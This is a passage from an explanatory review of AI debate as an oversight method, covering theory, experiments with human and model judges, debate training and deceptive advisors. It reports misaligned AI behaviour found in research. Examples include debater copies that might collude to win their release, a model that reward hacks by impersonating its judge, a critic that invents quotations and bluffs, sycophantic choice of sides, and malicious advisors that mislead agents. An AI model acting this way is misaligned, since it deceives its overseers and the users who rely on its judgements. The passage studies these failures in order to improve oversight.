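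No protocol can do much better, because a question whose answer depends on *n* bits of information requires the judge to read at least log₂(*n*) bits. But the result assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments. Bits are also an imperfect measure of human effort. An expert might need a day to reach a one-bit verdict on whether a clinical trial has a serious flaw.

### Could the advisors collude?

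Debate fails if the two debaters cooperate against the judge. The zero-sum reward is supposed to prevent this, since any deal that makes one debater better off makes the other worse off, even when the game is repeated. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody can define honesty precisely in advance, so the two could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward.

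*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022), an economics paper, studies advisors who can misreport at a cost that depends on the size of the lie. It finds that, of all the ways to consult them, only public advocacy, in which advisors with opposed interests speak publicly and in turn, is efficient, minimal and robust to collusion.

The advisors in that model have opposed interests, whereas AI debaters may be two copies of the same AI system. A zero-sum reward makes their scores conflict, but a trained system's objective may differ from its reward, as earlier sections explained. If both copies wanted people to release them, Bob might accept a loss to help Alice achieve that. Irving and colleagues point out that Bob could win by exposing such a plan, but he would do so only if he cared more about winning than about being released. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's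 internal activity. This would make intentional lies trivial to discover, but Bob would still need a reason to report them and a way to convince the judge.

### Winning without informing

Even debaters who never cooperate may win in ways that leave the judge badly informed. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic score, fixes this. The honest debater then averages −0.098 and the dishonest one −0.184, because the rule heavily penalizes the dishonest debater in the rare cases when the claim is false.

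A debater who expects to lose also has a reason to gamble on a confusing argument, because a heavy defeat is no worse for it than a narrow one. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could award graded scores, so that a debater gains nothing from a gamble that lowers its average score. They also suggest that the judge reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard and successfully argues why. If this reward were too easy to get, debaters would claim that every question is too hard.

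Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the debaters' arguments convey to the judge.

### A judge who is wrong from the start

All these protocols rely on human judgement, and people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Suppose a judge is convinced that natural remedies can't harm the liver, and Alice says that a herbal supplement is safe. Bob may know that it isn't, but all his arguments might depend on a premise that the judge rejects. Alice can then win with a false answer, and training will reward her for it.

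Irving and colleagues suggest choosing better judges, training them, or taking a majority vote. Voting helps if the judges make unrelated mistakes. If each of three judges is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if a common misconception makes each judge right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. The theorems don't help with such misconceptions either, because their standard of truth is human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the open problems for prover-estimator debate.

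The complexity analogy suggests that once a judge is capable enough, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve. A judge who can add two numbers and read a medical record is good enough to settle the count of liver injuries. But Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough to judge questions about values or conflicting evidence.

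## Does debate help people and weaker models judge correctly?

People usually judge more accurately after hearing two opposed AI advisors than after hearing one advisor who may be arguing for the wrong answer. The benefit is clearest when the advisors can show the judge evidence that the judge couldn't otherwise see. When the judge is a weaker AI model, debate's effect on accuracy ranges from solid gains to losses. Training models through debate has recently started to work on mathematics problems, where researchers can check the answers, but it remains unproven on open questions.

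### The standard experiment

Researchers test debate on questions with a known answer, pairing each right answer with a plausible wrong one. The judge can't reliably answer alone, either because the researchers have hidden a relevant text or because the judge lacks the skill. In a debate, two advisors each defend a different answer. In consultancy, the usual comparison, the judge hears only one advisor, and the researchers make that advisor defend the wrong answer half the time. Many studies also measure how well the judge does without help.

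*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But ordinary chatbots aren't wrong half the time, and this affects the comparison. If a judge believes a share *a* of the consultants who are right and rejects a share *b* of those who are wrong, then

accuracy = (*a* + *b*)/2

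When half of consultants argue for the wrong answer, a judge who believes right and wrong consultants alike 90% of the time is correct (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 50% of the time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the speaker describes an AI judge in earlier work that was about this trusting. With an advisor that is right 90% of the time, the same judge would be correct 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without being better than a fairly reliable chatbot, though consultancy is still a reasonable model of an advisor with an agenda.

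### Results up to 2024

Irving and colleagues' 2018 debate proposal included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program trained to recognise a digit from six random pixels, which it did 59.4% of the time. Two AI debaters saw the whole image, and each committed to a digit, one true and one false. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six, and the judge then chose the true digit 88.9% of the time. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them, and debate between opponents should work well when they can mislead only by withholding information.

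In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about long passages. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their human debaters had read a story, and the judges could see only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Many of the errors in consultancies arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Debate didn't help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

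By 2024, language models could debate well enough to help judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues had them debate on the same kind of reading task. Debate raised accuracy from 60% without help to 88% for human judges, and from 48% to 76% for weaker model judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but stronger consultants made them less accurate.

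Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The tasks included mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, and models played every role. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat the unaided judge when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, though the judge did better still when it could read the article. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

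A debate is easier to judge when the evidence is in an article that only the debaters can see. A debater can quote the decisive sentence, and software can confirm that it is in the article, so the judge gains a reliable fact. In a mathematics debate, the judge already has all the facts and must work out which argument is sound. A judge who can't solve the problem may find a fluent wrong argument as convincing as a right one.

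Kenton and colleagues also let the advisor choose which answer to defend, as a real advisor would. In consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the advisor had chosen the right or the wrong answer. In debate, they were slightly less likely to accept a right choice than in consultancy, but much more likely to reject a wrong one.

### Judges who already have a view

The judges in the 2023 reading study had no strong opinions about the stories, but people do have opinions about medicine. As the previous section described, a judge's false belief could let a dishonest debater win. Two recent studies tested debate on people with prior beliefs.

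In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones, before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The models had reference sources to cite.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technical topics. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each participant judged a more specific claim on the topic before and after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning one copy as a consultant.

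| Study | Judges | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | Debate | 64% | 71% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | Consultancy | 63% | 56% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | Debate | 62% | 69% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | Consultancy | 59% | 64% |
| Carro and colleagues | Mixed | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Mixed | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |

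In the COVID-19 study, sceptics gained as much from debate as other people did, but for them debate's advantage over consultancy could have been due to chance. A lone advisor did the most damage when it argued for a falsehood to judges who had started out right, only 49% of whom kept their correct answer. Consultancy also left people badly overconfident. Judges' stated confidence had a Brier score, for which lower is better, of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so judges did worse after consultancies than if they had always said 50%.

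The gain in the larger study looks impressive partly because it starts from below the 50% that guessing would produce. The percentages imply that about 92 people read a debate and then judged alone. If they had all flipped coins, they would have had about a 9% chance of matching or beating their 58% accuracy. The evidence is stronger when Carro and colleagues add the participants who read a debate before discussing it in a group, because 61.3% of the combined sample were right after reading. Among judges who were at least 75% confident, 74% were right.

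Pooling several people's verdicts after a debate helped, but having them discuss it as a group did not. With more weight given to confident answers, the pooled verdicts were 65% accurate, up from 46% for the same groups before the debate.

These studies measure whether debate beats a deliberately unreliable advisor. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether people who check an ordinary model's answers do better than people who simply accept them. They first re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people who chatted with a model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the model, and those who answered correctly had shorter conversations on average. This suggests that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy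 raises scores but doesn't catch the model's errors on questions the person knows nothing about.

In one trial with 192 people and GPT-3.5, the model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw a one-turn argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. So people who saw the short debate did no better than if they had simply accepted the model's answers.

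Checking an AI's answers can strengthen a false belief. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers used online research to check GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Half also got research guidance from the model, which made no overall difference. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers stress that they didn't test longer debates, which might do better.

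### When a weaker model judges

Human judges are too slow and expensive to rate millions of training answers, so developers would probably use AI judges for most of the work. Carro and colleagues gave the debates from their study to several models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop just missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72% to 48%.

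The stronger models probably knew most of the answers before the debate, so it could do little to improve their accuracy and could reduce it. The researchers also told some models to start with a true or false belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy as a judge from 50% to 60%, but it pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whatever belief it had started with. These instructions are a crude substitute for human beliefs, because a model may just be playing the role it was given.

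Panels of AI judges helped only if their members were different models. In panels of copies of one model, judges tended to give in to the majority, and outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. Panels of seven copies did no better than panels of three. A mixed panel of seven, however, improved from 58% to 64% by deliberating.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and another copy of the model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, there was no critic, and the proposer defended its own solution, so it wasn't forced to argue for something false. The scores average the judge's accuracy on correct solutions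 and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge couldn't score well by accepting everything.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

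The critic helped in the three cases where it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. A simpler prompt halved the gain in the first row, to 7.3 points, and five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule. But the explanation fits the earlier results, because a debater who can see text hidden from the judge also knows something that the judge can check but couldn't have found alone.

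In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), debaters argued about questions designed to expose common misconceptions. More capable judges chose the truth more often, while a more capable dishonest debater did no better than a weaker one. These results are encouraging for a developer who can train a specialist judge, but the experiment assumed that both debaters would argue in earnest.

### Training models by debate

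Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, but most experiments have only asked existing models to argue. In an early exception, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained a model on the reading task by having it debate itself. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate when they judged the trained debaters.

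The strongest evidence so far comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. Reward hacking here means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, much as models in earlier sections learned to exploit human raters.

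In ordinary training, Alice writes a solution and the judge votes on it eight times. If six votes are favourable, her reward is 0.75. In debate training, Bob writes a short critique before the judge votes, and he receives the rest of the reward, which is 0.25 in this example. Alice and Bob are the same model in different roles, so the model learns from both.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. She inserted remarks that impersonated the judge, used an authoritative tone, and claimed that problems were flawed. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions impersonated the judge. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell.

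With Bob, the judge stayed about as accurate as before, and Alice's accuracy didn't collapse. It peaked at 74.7% on new problems, compared with 72.6% in ordinary training and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The stability matters more than the 2-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so can't know when to stop training.

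Debate also worked in a mild test with a misaligned model. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, Alice learned during training to ignore the instruction, apparently because correct solutions were easier to defend. A model that had learned its goal in training, rather than being told to adopt it, might be much harder to correct.

But Bob didn't become an honest critic. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also learned to quibble about the wording of problems. He was told to confirm correct solutions, but this made no difference because his reward was higher when Alice lost. At first, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which impressed the judge. The researchers prevented this with a limit of up to 150 words, but such a limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit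 the judge unless developers restrict them.

The problem got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly, without reasoning first. Bob invented quotations and bluffed, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply restored most of the lost accuracy, though she too used capital letters and accusations. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether that meant attacking or supporting Alice's solution. He could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he improved only slowly at persuading the judge.

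Other researchers have found that having a critic matters more than how skilled the critic is at winning. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and picking those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Picking stronger critiques brought no clear further gain, although the main tests covered only 28 questions. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique provided almost all of debate's benefit and that rebuttals had no measurable added benefit.

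These exchanges lasted only a few turns, and none used the long process that gives debate its theoretical power, in which a dispute is narrowed to one checkable step. The experiments therefore support getting an independent critique before trusting an answer, but they provide much less evidence about whether debate can settle questions far beyond the judge's ability.

### Advisors of unknown loyalty

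The judge of a debate knows that one side is probably wrong, but a user with a single advisor may have no idea whether it is hostile. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy, Olle Häggström and Stuart Armstrong proposed studying this problem with chess. Researchers would train some oracles to help a player win and others to make the player lose by giving bad but plausible advice, and the player wouldn't know which kind they had. Chess suits this because programs can play far better than any human, players can't easily tell whether a clever-looking move is a trap, and researchers can measure afterwards how good each piece of advice was.

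In 2023, members of the LessWrong forum tried a version with human advisors, which they called deception chess. A weak player faced a stronger opponent and took advice from three experts, one honest and two trying to make the player lose. The player had to judge from the experts' explanations whom to trust.

A few such games can show which tricks deceptive experts use, but they can't measure how well the advice works. A player who picked one expert at random and followed only that expert would get the honest one a third of the time. A player with a 63% chance of winning each game would still lose three in a row about 5% of the time. The result also depends on the size of the skill gaps, and human experts may be far worse at inventing convincing lies than a model trained to do it.

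In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) put language models in the advised player's position. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had to find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best deal among online listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5, which had the correct answer, gave advice at each step, with instructions either to help or to mislead.

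Without advice, the models succeeded about 70% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, but malicious advice lowered it by 41 percentage points. Being good at a task didn't reliably protect a model from malicious advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the websites and only 10 on the code.

The models could often recognise bad advice when asked to assess it. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the malicious advisor's recommended actions at −0.47 on average and the helpful advisor's at 0.54. They seem to have failed because they trusted the advisor and didn't assess its advice unprompted. Warning them that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 of the lost points.

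A more elaborate safeguard recovered 36 points. It asks the model to rate the recommended action without seeing the advisor's argument, and separately asks what the model would do on its own. It keeps a trust score *λ*, which starts at 0.5. After a first rating *v*, the score becomes

*λ* = 0.5 + *v*|*v*|/4

If the two actions differ, the agent follows the advice only when *λ* is higher than *τ*, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone. Suppose *τ* is 0.7. A rating of 0.54 for the recommended action raises *λ* only to 0.57, so the agent ignores the advice. It would follow a first recommendation only if it rated the action at least about 0.9.

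The safeguard therefore protects the agent largely by making it rely on itself. When the advisor was helpful, the safeguard lowered success by 17 points, which removed most of the advisor's benefit. Using the safeguard still makes sense for a model that already succeeds 70% of the time, but a patient who knows little about medicine can't rely on their own knowledge in the same way. The study used only 24 tasks, and in the main tests nobody warned the models that the advisor might be hostile.

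### From known answers to open questions

Researchers need an answer key to measure accuracy, so they study questions that have one, but the key may be wrong. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, reports that machine-made labels in existing datasets were often incorrect, so the researchers abandoned several datasets. For the study of 507 people, Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them.

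Some of a patient's questions have a correct answer, as these laboratory questions do. If the patient asks whether a drug damages the liver in 1 patient in 100, a debater can point to the trial that supports the answer. But whether the pain relief is worth that risk depends on the patient's own priorities, and two debaters could argue opposite sides with accurate, relevant arguments. An experiment that scores the judge as right or wrong can't show whether hearing those arguments would help the patient make a better decision.

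*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested debate on 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions. The researchers first recorded which side each of four models favoured. They then described a judge with the opposite outlook and let the model choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the side the judge would like, which is a form of sycophancy.

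The models were nevertheless more persuasive when they argued for the side they had originally favoured. The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But this advantage favours the true answer only if the models' beliefs are true. If both debaters are copies of one model with the same false belief, the copy arguing for the falsehood may be more persuasive. Another model rated arguments as better written when they went against the debater's own view, so the quality of the writing was a poor guide to what the debater believed.

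Wrong answers are also much more common in laboratory tasks than in ordinary advice. Suppose a chatbot is right about 95% of routine medical questions, and a patient who hears a debate picks the right side 88% of the time, like the human judges in the 2024 reading study. That patient would make fewer mistakes by accepting the chatbot's answers without a debate. The comparison changes if the other 5% are the questions on which the chatbot's sponsor has money at stake, or the rare, important ones on which a hostile advisor has been waiting to lie. The patient can't tell which of these situations they are in from an average accuracy figure.
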